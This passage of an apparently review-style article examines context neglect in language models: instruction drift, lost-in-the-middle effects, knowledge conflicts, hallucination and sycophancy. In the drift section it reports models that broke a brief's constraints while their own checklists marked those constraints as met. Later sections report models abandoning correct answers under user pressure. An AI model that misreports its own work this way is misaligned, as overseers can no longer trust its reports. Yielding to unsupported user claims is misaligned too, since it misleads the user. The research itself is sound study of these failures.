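| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
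| Two general sentences | When drift appeared | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona prompt | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona prompt | When drift appeared | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | When drift appeared | 18.9 | 87% |

Giving reminders only after drift appeared had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, and the reminders' content mattered more than their timing. For the most effective reminder, another model compared recent ratings with the starting ones and wrote two to four sentences about what to change, such as showing more restlessness in the current situation. That result may overstate the method's benefit, because the same list of symptoms was used to guide the correction and to score the outcome. Leins and colleagues also tested this type of reminder only when drift triggered it.

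On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals that included the full persona prompt and fell by 5.2 across the others. Restating the prompt stopped the decline but did not restore the original persona. The experiment's design may explain part of this shortfall, because each rating covered two of the student's replies and only the first was given with the reminder. Specific instructions succeeded, which suggests that the models also had trouble applying the persona to the current topic.

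Reminders worked less consistently in Kruthof's study, where models had to review the brief after the second and fourth turns. The rate of departures from the brief fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama could recite the constraints throughout, so a failure to recall them does not explain its departures.

### Does drift level off?

Dilution would produce a flattening curve. If attention is spread evenly across tokens, adding 2,000 tokens to a 2,000-token context cuts a 200-token prompt's share from 10% to 5%, while adding them to a 20,000-token context cuts it only from 1% to 0.9%. A plateau after many turns is therefore weak evidence about the cause, but a plateau after a single turn is harder to attribute to length.

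Findings differ on when drift levels off, partly because studies measure different things. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' divergence from their goals settled at a finite level in rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations, and that reminders lowered that level. In Kruthof's study, Flash-Lite's adherence fell at the second turn and then stayed roughly flat. In the study by Leins and colleagues, personas were still fading after 28 messages. They suggest that a task-oriented user keeps reintroducing the goal, whereas the friend in their conversations never restated the student's persona.

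In the longest sessions, drift appears early and accumulates little. Ding and colleagues examined 57 sessions, mostly software work, and found drift already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, after which it eased slightly. Compaction, in which an agent replaces older context with a summary, changed the score by only 0.03 points on average across 169 occasions. If the growing context had caused the drift, shortening the context should have reversed some of it.

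The size of the shift is less certain than its timing. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by an average of only 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, and five AI judges disagreed even about the direction. In September 2026, the researchers added newer models and found a shift of 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. Drift in long agent sessions is therefore not inevitable, although these figures measure an assistant's default manner, not its obedience to a system prompt.

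### How much of this is neglect?

Instruction drift fits the behavioural form of the hypothesis well when an instruction still applies but its effect on the replies shrinks, as happened with the French-speaking chatbots and the simulated students. Split-softmax and Xiang's interventions support the strong form, in which low attention causes the drift, but only in small or old models.

Kruthof's results fit the weak form better. The constraints lost most of their force when the user made a request that was in tension with them, which suggests that the models gave the latest request too much weight. The user was entitled to ask for a more novel proposal, but a model that could not deliver one within the constraints should have told the user. Of the five commercial models' 282 departures from the constraints, only two came with an open attempt to renegotiate. In most of the others, the model's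 own checklist marked the constraint as met.

Dilution is therefore probably only one of several causes of drift, and in current models the content of the context seems to matter at least as much as its length. A retailer whose assistant has stopped citing clauses could test this by replacing the twenty delivery messages with neutral text of the same length. If the assistant then cited clauses again, length alone did not cause it to stop.

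## Why do models miss information in long inputs?

Neglect can be tested more cleanly in a long document than in a conversation, because researchers can move a single fact and leave everything else unchanged. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest when it came in the middle. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

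### How large is the effect now?

Li, Li and colleagues repeated the task with eight newer models in four languages. Each prompt held 20 documents, with the answer-bearing document in one of five positions. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. The other six models fell between 2.1 and 3.5. With 500 questions per position, chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores, so part of these gaps may be noise. But most models still scored lower when the answer was in the middle than when it was near either end.

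The curves were flatter when two DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had not picked out the most relevant document. The cause of the other errors was unclear. So even in a task about finding a document, many errors came from how the model handled what it had found.

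Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, used a harder test. They put a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text and measured how often nine models from Chinese developers solved it. The surrounding text was ordinary prose, maths problems with worked solutions, or maths problems without answers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end of the longest input to the middle.

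| Model | Ordinary prose | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Newer* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | −4 | −18 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | – | +2 | −34 |
| GLM-5.1 | – | +2 | −50 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | – | −32 | −54 |
| *Older* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −2 | 0 | −22 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −2 | −6 | −36 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −14 | −34 | −48 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | +2 | −88 | −94 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −32 | −94 | −88 |

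Each score rests on only 50 problems and could be off by as much as 14 points, but the pattern is still clear. Three of the five older models lost almost nothing when ordinary prose surrounded the problem, so a middle position did little harm by itself. The large drops came when the surrounding text resembled the problem. Three of the four newer models did well when the surrounding text was worked solutions, but all four did worse when it was unanswered problems.

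When the problem was in the middle of the input, 76% of the older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. An input full of open questions also makes it harder to tell which one to answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these failures might be better described as distraction by similar questions than as an effect of position. When they added a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models came within 4 points of their usual accuracy on problems placed at the end.

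A refund policy is more like the maths problems than the ordinary prose, because clause 9 is one of dozens of clauses written in the same style, and several others may also set a number of days.

It is hard to predict from developers' published scores how their models would do here. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context tests in the official reports on the four newer models and found none in the main results tables. DeepSeek reported a single score, 51.5 on LongBench-V2, for the version of its model without chat training. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.1, reported scores on three of the tests for a much smaller stand-in model. All four developers emphasized coding and agent tasks, which do not control where the relevant information appears in the input.

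A long input can also worsen a model's answers in ways unrelated to any particular fact. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines how an assistant's stored notes about a user lead it to leave out information the user needs for a decision. A Gemini model omitted critical items 16% of the time with no notes and 64% of the time with only a note of a certain preference. With a long memory, it omitted them 40% of the time without that note and 63% of the time with it. The note therefore added 48 percentage points on its own but only 23 in the long memory, roughly half as much.

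### Why the middle is weak

One proposed cause is the transformer's design. Under causal masking, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Residual connections add each layer's result to its input, giving a token's own information a direct path through the network. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows that these two features create a U-shaped pattern of influence before any training.

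In an untrained model, queries and keys are random, so each token spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and the tokens before it. In a two-layer network without residual connections, given four tokens, the first layer leaves the first token with only its own content, gives the second an average of the first two, and so on. In the second layer, the fourth token averages all four results. The first token contributed to all of them and the fourth to only one, so the four tokens' shares of influence on the final result are 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, in order. If residual connections preserve half of each token's previous content at each layer, the shares become 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%, and the middle tokens have the least influence.

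For a long input and $H$ layers without residual connections, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at relative position $x$, where 0 is the start of the input and 1 is the end:

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two or more layers, a token's influence grows without limit towards the start of the input and falls to zero at the end. Residual connections add a spike at the final token. To check the theory, Chowdhury took an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, and measured how much a small change to each of 2,048 tokens altered the model's final internal state. The predicted and measured rankings of positions had a correlation of 0.99. Training increased the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000.

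The theory suggests a source for the two opposing pressures, one favouring early text and the other nearby text. It also helps explain how a system prompt can lose influence despite its favoured position. In the two-layer network without residual connections, a prompt that fills the first 10% of the context has 33% of the influence, but its share falls to 5.6% once the conversation has grown so long that the prompt fills only 1%. An early position slows this dilution, and extra layers slow it further, but they don't prevent it.

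However, a valley in average influence does not necessarily lead to wrong answers, because a trained attention head can give a relevant token a far higher score than its neighbours, wherever the token is. Chowdhury therefore does not treat influence as a measure of retrieval accuracy. Chowdhury also tested only small models. The narrow gaps in the larger models suggest that training can largely compensate for the valley, at least with 20 documents.

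Position encodings may also contribute. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. The match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between them, and tends to weaken as that distance grows. This would favour the end of the input but not the beginning. Chowdhury found the same U-shape in the untrained model with and without RoPE, because rotating random queries and keys leaves them random. RoPE could still have an effect in trained models, whose queries and keys are no longer random.

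Attention sinks, tokens that draw heavy attention while contributing almost nothing, leave less attention for the middle of the input. An attention head must distribute all its attention even when no token is useful, and much of it goes to these sinks. Most sinks are at the very start of the input, but they cannot explain why models easily find facts there, because the attention they draw contributes almost nothing. Hsieh and colleagues provided better evidence that attention matters. In 2024, they estimated how much attention each position receives regardless of content and subtracted it. By Chowdhury's account, this significantly improved models' use of the middle, which supports the strong form of the hypothesis for the models they tested.

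Training data probably contributes as well. Every text gives a model practice at relating neighbouring tokens, but only very long texts give it practice at relating tokens 30,000 places apart. The study by Li, Li and colleagues provides indirect evidence that training matters. DeepSeek-V4's gap between positions was 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic, although the architecture was the same. (Arabic text may also break into more tokens, which would make the input longer.) If training is partly responsible, more training might help, and some researchers now train models to give the same answers when information is in a weak position as when it is in a strong one.

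### Finding a fact and using it

These explanations all concern whether information reaches the model's answer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model does worse on long inputs even when it can find the information.

The researchers used four tasks that models handle well in short prompts: school maths problems, the MMLU exam, short programming exercises, and adding three numbers from a list of 50. They split each task into evidence, such as the list of numbers, and a question, such as which three to add. They put the evidence at the beginning of the input, the question at the end, and essays by Paul Graham in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact matches as correct.

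With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On the addition task, much of the loss appeared within 7,000 tokens. Llama's accuracy fell by 59%, while its recitation score fell by only 8%. Across the experiments, Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85% despite perfect retrieval.

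They then removed possible sources of distraction, one at a time, in Llama and in a second open model, Mistral 7B:

- Replacing the essays with 30,000 blank spaces still left losses of at least 7% on every task, and 48% for Llama on the addition task.
- Moving the evidence next to the question, with the spaces in front of both, left losses of up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.
- Masking the filler, so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question, left losses of 8 to 50 points at the longest length.

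Masking is the most important control for the hypothesis because it prevents the filler from receiving attention, which rules out attention dilution by the filler. But the evidence and the question were still 30,000 positions apart, which could have changed how strongly they matched. Moving the evidence removed that distance, but the spaces could still draw attention. So neither control shows that attention to the evidence stayed the same. Doing both at once would have been informative, because in models like these, which encode relative distance, it should almost recreate the short prompt and nearly eliminate the loss. "Length alone" therefore probably covers two separate effects, distance and competition from extra tokens.

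The effect was also much weaker in commercial models. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on inputs padded with blank spaces. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on a task, and Gemini lost at most 11 and improved on the maths problems. Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to about 15%. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the model may have stopped giving answers in the required form. Its results on two other tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. Because the commercial models sometimes refused to recite long inputs, the researchers did not measure their retrieval, and the evidence for perfect retrieval comes only from two small open models.

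In their remedy, the model first recites the relevant evidence from the long input, then receives a new, short prompt containing only the recited evidence and the question. For Mistral, this raised accuracy on maths problems in 26,250-token inputs from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard long-document test. The method depends on accurate recitation. If the retailer's assistant recited the 30-day rule but left out clause 9, the second prompt would not include the exception.

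### When an event changes the right answer

A model can also find a statement easily but miss, or fail to act on, a later fact that makes it out of date. Suppose a customer asks the retailer to deliver everything to her office and later mentions that she has left her job. The assistant should stop sending parcels to the office, although nobody has told it to. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) distinguish between failing to retrieve the old preference and retrieving it but failing to revise it after the event. They point out that existing memory tests could not separate these two errors.

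A December 2026 paper reports an extreme case of the second error. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an article on a news site written by an AI model, summarises the results. The experiment used nine models and 27,720 test items. The models were almost always right when a user said outright that a preference had changed, but when an event only implied the change, their accuracy was between 2.2% and 13.3%, against 93.3% for people. On the least ambiguous items, people scored 90.0% and the models 2.2%.

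Barlark reports that the models scored significantly worse than chance. A model that overlooked the event and guessed would have done better, so these models must have consistently chosen the old preference. The paper rules out a failure to retrieve information from a long context, and finds that more time to reason did not solve the problem. Blind scoring of the models' written reasoning showed that some models correctly worked out what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that had not.

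Accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. In an evaluation, a model might assume that it should report what the user said, in which case some of its errors would come from misreading the task. But the conversational version also led models to override preferences that users had stated explicitly, so it made them more willing to revise without improving their judgment of when to do so.

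Models can also miss explicit retractions. *HabitusMem* (2026), a study of assistants that store a user's preferences, reports scores of one, two and zero correct answers out of ten on questions about a withdrawn preference. Ten questions are too few to estimate how common these errors are.

### Neglect or failed reasoning?

Low contextual influence alone doesn't show whether a model neglected a passage or reasoned badly about it. If clause 9 barely raises the chance that the assistant refuses the refund, the assistant may have ignored the clause, or it may have applied it and miscounted the days since the purchase. Wrong answers are better evidence, because a model that neglects a passage should answer much as it would without it, while the errors of a model that reasons badly should depend on what the passage contains.

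The classic U-shaped curve mostly reflects neglect. The model can answer the same question from the same documents when the right document is at either end, so an inability to answer cannot explain the drop in accuracy when it is in the middle. Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to explain by neglect alone, because many of the errors matched the answers to neighbouring problems. The target had too little influence on the model's answers and the surrounding text had too much, which fits the weak form of the hypothesis.

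Neglect could explain some of the losses that Du and colleagues found. A model that can recite a passage on request may still not use it when solving the problem, just as Kruthof's models could recite constraints that they then failed to follow. But one of the published examples looks more like failed reasoning. Given that $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$, a model correctly answered that $x_3$ is 146. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, it correctly inferred that $x_2$ equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it could not solve the problem because it did not have the value of $x_2$. Du and colleagues do not report how many errors were of this kind.

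The implied-preference results are examples of behavioural neglect, at least for the models that inferred what the event meant but still chose the old preference. The event affected their answers far less than it should have. Putting it in a more prominent place would probably not have helped those models, because they had already considered it in their reasoning and failed to apply it only in the final choice.

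## Which hallucinations come from neglecting the context?

A model that misses a fact in its context often gives a false answer instead of indicating that it has no answer. But models also invent answers when the context never contained the fact, so attributing a hallucination to neglect requires first checking whether the fact was there.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses the example of football's world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. If a prompt mentions Spain's win and asks who the champions are, a model trained before the final that answers "Argentina" may have neglected the prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention the final, "Argentina" is just as false, but the model had no relevant context to neglect. A model can also give the prompt too much weight. This happens if a prompt states that the capital of Poland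 is London and the model repeats this in answer to a sincere question about geography, despite having good grounds for answering "Warsaw".

Contextual hallucination is a broader category than neglect. The retailer's assistant invented a restocking fee that the policy neither supports nor rules out. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls such additions extrinsic hallucinations, and calls those that contradict the source intrinsic. Neglect of a particular fact best explains the intrinsic kind. When the assistant invented the fee, the only text it clearly neglected was the instruction to answer from the policy.

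The reverse of neglect, in which irrelevant context influences a model's answer, can also cause errors. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that in over 60% of cases, models abandoned previously correct answers after reading an unrelated passage. For example, a model might correctly name the director of *The Dark Knight*, then fail to do so after reading a paragraph about medieval poetry.

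### Translations that lost their source

The idea that models hallucinate because they neglect the context predates chatbots and comes from machine translation, where the output should depend almost entirely on the source sentence. In an example from *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), an English sentence about Republicans Abroad not holding an election was missing a few letters because of typing errors. The model translated it into Chinese as a statement that administrators may keep or delete comments.

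In 2021, Voita and colleagues suggested that hallucinations occur when a translation model relies too much on the words it has already written and too little on the source text. They calculated the share each contributed to the next word, and found that the source's share fell when they forced a model to continue from random words. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) similarly found that a model largely ignored the source after the researchers inserted a meaningless token into its output. But both experiments produced hallucinations by altering the text the model was continuing, and the alteration itself may have drawn the model away from the source.

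Xu and colleagues instead damaged the source sentences and let the model translate freely. They compared 2,200 hallucinations with good translations of the undamaged sentences. The source's relative contribution to the output was slightly higher in the hallucinations, so the model was still using the source. But it used the source badly, because most of the contribution came from a few source words and hardly changed as the model wrote, whereas in a good translation it shifts from word to word.

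*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) studied errors that occurred without any tampering. Professional annotators had marked 323 of its 3,415 German-to-English translations as hallucinations. A score based on low source contribution ranked a completely detached translation, one that has nothing to do with the source, as more suspicious than another translation 98.7% of the time, against 93.5% for a score based on the model's own confidence. For hallucinations of all kinds, the figures were 84.9% and 83.0%. Neglect of the source therefore seems to explain detached translations well, and partly wrong ones less well. The two studies calculated contribution differently, which may explain some of their disagreement.

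Low source contribution may itself result from bad training data. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) traced some hallucinations to unusual training examples and others to noise in the training data. A model trained on translations that don't match their sources could learn to rely less on the source, and hallucinate as a result.

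### When a document contradicts stored knowledge

In large language models, the context also competes with stored knowledge. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict. Experiments usually give a model a false statement that contradicts its stored knowledge, so that a false answer shows the model used the context.

Models mostly follow the context when it consists of one clear passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models did so 97–100% of the time for facts of low certainty and 94–99% for facts of high certainty, so strong stored knowledge made only a small difference.

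It made a larger difference in the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, who gave 31 models a single false sentence and then a question, as in the Polish example. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the models gave the stored answer 24% of the time. Larger models did so more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. Seventeen of the 31 models also gave the stored answer more often for countries that people write about more, which fits the idea that strong associations can override a condition in the prompt. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* proposed the same explanation for Elon Ganor and Elon Musk. But Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no effect of frequency.

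Small changes to the prompt often mattered more than the choice of model. Rewording the question alone changed how often a model gave the stored answer by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false sentence from 29% to 93%. The same kind of paragraph lowered that share by as much as 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 points in Ministral models. Attention dilution might explain the drops, but it cannot explain the rise.

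In these experiments, a model that answers "Warsaw" despite the prompt is responding sensibly, unless the user wanted it to play along. If the prompt contained a true report of Spain's victory, ignoring it would be neglect. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that repeating the context to make models rely on it more can help, but does harm when they should rely on stored knowledge instead.

Yu and colleagues, whose study Fouilhé and colleagues set out to replicate, identified some attention heads that promote the answer from the context and others that promote the answer from memory. Later work found that these heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. Weak "context heads" are therefore unlikely to explain neglect in general.

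Context can also lose its influence after the model has attended to it. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) describes a study by Sun and colleagues in which a model attended to the correct context about 65% of the time but lost the information as it wrote a longer answer, while its feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's stored knowledge, added material from memory. This supports the behavioural form of the hypothesis but counts against the strong form, because the model had attended to the correct context.

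### The dial between context and memory

The dial that Minder and colleagues found is the clearest evidence that one internal mechanism can control whether a model answers from the context or from its own knowledge. They found it using pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction to use or ignore a false context, so any difference inside the model came from that instruction. If the context states that the capital of France is London, a model passes only if it answers "London" when told to use the context and "Paris" when told to ignore it.

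The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples of this task, then used activation patching on the outputs of its attention layers. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the final answer, but "London" became probable only after layer 24. The model apparently selects a source before it retrieves the answer.

Next, they looked for the choice in the activations after layer 16, at the last token of the prompt. Call this list of numbers $h$. They trained a direction $u$, a list of the same length, so that swapping the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ between two paired runs would also swap their answers. With $u$ scaled to length one, they could then set that part by hand:

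$$\tilde h = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

The formula replaces the component of $h$ along $u$ with a chosen value $c$. Setting $c$ to 6 made the model follow the context, and −6 made it rely on memory. The model passed 83% of pairs when it was steered this way with the written instruction deleted from the prompts, compared with 95% when it had the instruction and no steering.

The ordinary chat version of Llama passed 73% of pairs when steered along the same direction, far more than with written instructions. In the base version, which has had no chat training, steering failed completely on questions without examples but worked well when the prompt included ten examples. Gemma 2 and Mistral each needed their own direction, so the direction transfers between versions of a model but not between model families.

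It also worked best when the model could copy its answer from the text. Models did less well when they had to reason from a changed premise, such as when the context states that 5 equals 9 and the question asks for (5 + 1)/2.

These results don't show that a wrongly set dial causes sycophancy or instruction drift. The prompts didn't include long conversations or user opinions that conflicted with a document, and Minder and colleagues leave the dial's effect on instruction-following to future work. Adjusting the dial also can't resolve a conflict between clause 9 and what the customer says, because both are in the context.

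Islam and colleagues argue that even the choice between context and memory needs two directions, one for each source, because the sources can support or complete each other as well as conflict. They used these directions to examine answers that Llama-3.1-8B had based on supplied documents. Memory's share of the combined score was 54% in hallucinated answers and 51% in faithful ones.

They then generated 450 answers again while resetting the memory and context scores to their average levels in faithful answers. Hallucinations fell from 243 to 193. Lowering only the memory score reduced them to 202, while raising only the context score reduced them to 221. The balance between the two sources therefore accounts for some contextual hallucinations, but about four-fifths remained. Sun and colleagues achieved a larger reduction, by 73 answers, with a broader adjustment. Islam and colleagues conclude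 that their memory direction is neither the only mechanism behind hallucination nor a complete one.

### What instruction tuning changes

Before a language model becomes a chatbot, it goes through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good replies. A chat template marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction tuning can teach a model to use the user's text less.

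Researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in unrelated text and asked eight open models to find it. Most tuned models did worse than their untuned versions. When the researchers removed the chat template from the prompt, performance recovered, and some tuned models did better than their untuned versions. The tuned models therefore still had the ability to find the sentence, but the template kept them from using it fully.

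Wang and colleagues also found that the template moved attention from the user's text towards the assistant's. They measured this in the head that attended most to the user's text without the template. Selecting a head that way makes some drop likely whatever the template does, so their intervention is better evidence. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the template lowered recall from 95.8% to 92.1%, and increasing attention to the user's text raised it to 93.8%, recovering a little under half of the loss. Accuracy on questions that required arithmetic fell slightly, from 46.2% to 45.8%. This is modest support for the strong form, in old models with short context windows.

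The researchers argue that this happens because many training examples don't require the user's text. If a model can already answer a question without that text, it can learn to give the right reply while paying little attention to it. They used attention to measure dependence and classed only 10–23% of the instructions in three popular training sets as context-dependent.

The fix adds a special token to those instructions during tuning. The user can then include the token in a prompt when the answer should come from the supplied text. This raised scores on SQuAD, a reading test, by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and training set. The largest gain was on the hidden-sentence test, where one version of Llama-2-7B rose from 34% to 70%. But that version's score for general helpfulness fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, and three of the nine combinations scored lower on that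 measure. The token may also teach a model the style of the selected examples, and someone has to decide when to use it.

Post-training can strengthen or weaken the influence of context. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, it lowered the rate at which Qwen3 models gave the stored answer by 13 points on average, but raised it by 21 points for Ministral's Instruct models. Ministral's Reasoning models moved 5 points towards the context.

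The result also fits poorly with a common explanation of sycophancy. The customer's claim about 60 days is user text too, so a model that had simply learned to discount user text should be harder to persuade.

### Scattered facts and orders not to invent

Things other than stored knowledge can also keep a model from using its context. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) added invented facts about fictional characters to text from Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, so that models could not have memorized a conflicting answer. They tested four of the cheaper commercial models of 2025. Each 30-question quiz tested whether a model could find a stated fact, draw an inference from the facts, and say when the story did not contain an answer.

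In some quizzes, the facts formed one paragraph. In others, the researchers scattered ten facts through the text in one of nine patterns, such as clustered in the middle or near both ends. They also ran every quiz with an added instruction that banned guesses, told the model to say so if the story did not mention the answer, and ended "Don't make it up." The table shows the percentage of stated facts that each model found when the text filled its context window, averaged over positions or patterns.

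| Model | One paragraph | Scattered | One paragraph, guesses banned | Scattered, guesses banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 81 | 97 | 81 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89 | 72 | 72 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 67 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 89 |

Scattering the facts lowered every model's accuracy, though DeepSeek's hardly fell under the standard prompt. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili argue that this differs from the lost-in-the-middle effect, because Claude got only 20% of the inferences right even when most of the scattered facts were near the start or end of the context. It averaged 48% when the facts were in a single paragraph.

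Their most striking result is less secure. GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when they were placed in one pattern mostly near the edges of the context, and none when they were clustered around the middle. The researchers report this difference as overwhelmingly statistically significant, but the ten answers in each quiz came from one prompt, so they are not ten independent trials. In the quiz where it found none of the facts, the model also drew no correct inferences and got full marks for admitting that answers were missing. It could have produced all three scores by treating every question as unanswerable.

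At full length, with the facts in one paragraph, the ban on guessing cut GPT-5 mini's invented answers to unanswerable questions from 27% to 10%, but raised the share of stated facts it missed from 11% to 28%. The model often denied that the story contained facts that were there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss of accuracy a "safety tax". The other three models lost little or no accuracy in the same test.

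Reducing one kind of mistake can increase another. If a retailer told its assistant never to invent a rule, the assistant might make up fewer restocking fees, but it might also tell customers that the policy doesn't mention clearance goods when clause 9 covers them. Counting only invented rules would make the change look like an improvement even if the assistant had become more likely to neglect clause 9.

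### How large a share could neglect explain?

No study gives an overall figure, and a single figure would mean little, because the answer depends on what people ask. Let $q$ be the share of questions that the context can answer, $m$ the error rate on those questions, and $f$ the rate at which a model invents answers to the rest. The share of errors that occur when the answer was available is then

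$$\frac{q\,m}{q\,m + (1-q)\,f}$$

In Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's results for the standard prompt, across all lengths, GPT-5 mini missed 3.6% of stated facts and invented answers to 25.9% of unanswerable questions. By a rough calculation from these rates, neglecting the context could explain at most 12% of the model's errors if the context answers half of all questions, and at most 56% if it answers nine in ten.

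| Model | Context answers half of questions | Context answers nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 92% |

These percentages overstate the share of hallucinations that neglect could explain, because they count every missed fact as an error, even when the model said that the story didn't mention it. But the standard prompt told models to give the most logical answer when the story did not state one, which probably encouraged them to invent answers and lowered the percentages. The calculation also leaves out questions that require inference, where most of the models made more mistakes.

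For a chatbot that answers from memory, $q$ is close to zero, so neglect could explain almost none of its errors. Neglect could be the main source of error for an assistant given a policy that answers nearly every question, especially if the model often misses stated facts.

Automated grading adds another uncertainty. *Task Matters* warns that a model acting as judge may be biased by its own stored knowledge. If the judge has learned that shops usually allow 30 days, it might accept an answer that ignores clause 9, and the error would not be counted.

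## Does sycophancy come from too little weight on evidence or too much on the user?

The retailer's assistant could promise the customer a 60-day window for two reasons. It might give clause 9 too little weight, so that little counts against the customer's view. Or it might weigh the clause correctly but treat the customer's claim as much stronger evidence than it is. The two stronger forms of the common-cause hypothesis depend on the first explanation being correct.

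By definition, a factually sycophantic model would have answered correctly without the user's claim. Neglect of evidence could still contribute by leaving the model only slightly more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that the assistant, having half ignored clause 9, is 55% confident in the 14-day limit. If a customer who is right 60% of the time disagrees, the assistant's confidence should fall to 45%, and it would change its answer without over-weighting the customer. Had it started at 95%, the same claim should have lowered its confidence only to 93%. A model's confidence before the user speaks therefore helps to distinguish the two explanations.

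### Giving in when certain

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times and measured how much the answers varied. They then offered each model a different option, which was always wrong, and recorded whether it switched. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when its repeated answers had all agreed and 77% when they had varied. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 6% and 22%. A weak preference for the original answer therefore explains some of the switching.

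Uncertainty doesn't explain all of the switching. On questions where a model had given the same answer all hundred times, the switching rate, averaged over the seven models, ranged from 10% in economics to 29% in medical diagnosis. That consistency suggests that the model's probability for its answer is above about 97%, and an ordinary suggestion should almost never overturn that. Guo and colleagues' term for these cases, "pure sycophancy", is too broad, because their main results come from a message that only asked the model to consider another option, without saying that anyone believed it. Models generally switched more often when the user claimed to believe the option, and more often still when the message attributed it to a physician or a panel of economists.

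In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how much models follow a user's stance when the prompt contains no new evidence to neglect. They wrote about 11,000 prompts on 349 factual claims, varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim, and discarded prompts that contained new evidence. Other models estimated the probability of the claim expressed in each prompt and reply. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's, multiplied by 100, so a score of 20 means that replies move about a fifth as far as the user's stance. A user's belief alone is weak evidence, so a slope slightly above zero might be warranted, but a large one gives the user too much weight.

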